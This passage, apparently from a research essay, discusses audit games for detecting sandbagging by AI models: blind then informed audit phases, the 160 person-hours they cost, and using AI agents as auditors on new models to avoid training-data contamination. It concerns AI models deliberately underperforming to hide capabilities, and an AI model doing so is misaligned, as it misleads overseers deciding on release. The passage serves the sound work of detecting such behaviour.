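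Parts of this have worked in practice. Shenoy and colleagues had their auditors record their suspicions after 30, 60 and 90 minutes, which shows that people can commit to a verdict before they continue. After their blind game, Taylor and colleagues ran an unblinded analysis in which both teams tried more ways to detect sandbagging. They caution that success at this stage is not strong evidence that the auditors could have won while blind. The same caution would apply to any fault an auditor finds only in the second pass.

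The main drawback is the time required. The first phase of the sandbagging game took 160 person-hours for five models, and a laboratory about to release a model may not want to wait for a second search. If time is short and the only question is whether the model is safe to release, the informed search should take priority, and the blind pass can be brief.

AI auditors make the procedure cheaper and allow a better test of it. One copy of an agent could audit the models blind while another received the training details, so researchers could measure how much that knowledge changes hits and false alarms. The models would have to be new, because the agent's own training data may include descriptions of a published game. Shenoy and colleagues raised this problem with earlier tests based on published research code, and used new research projects in their own.
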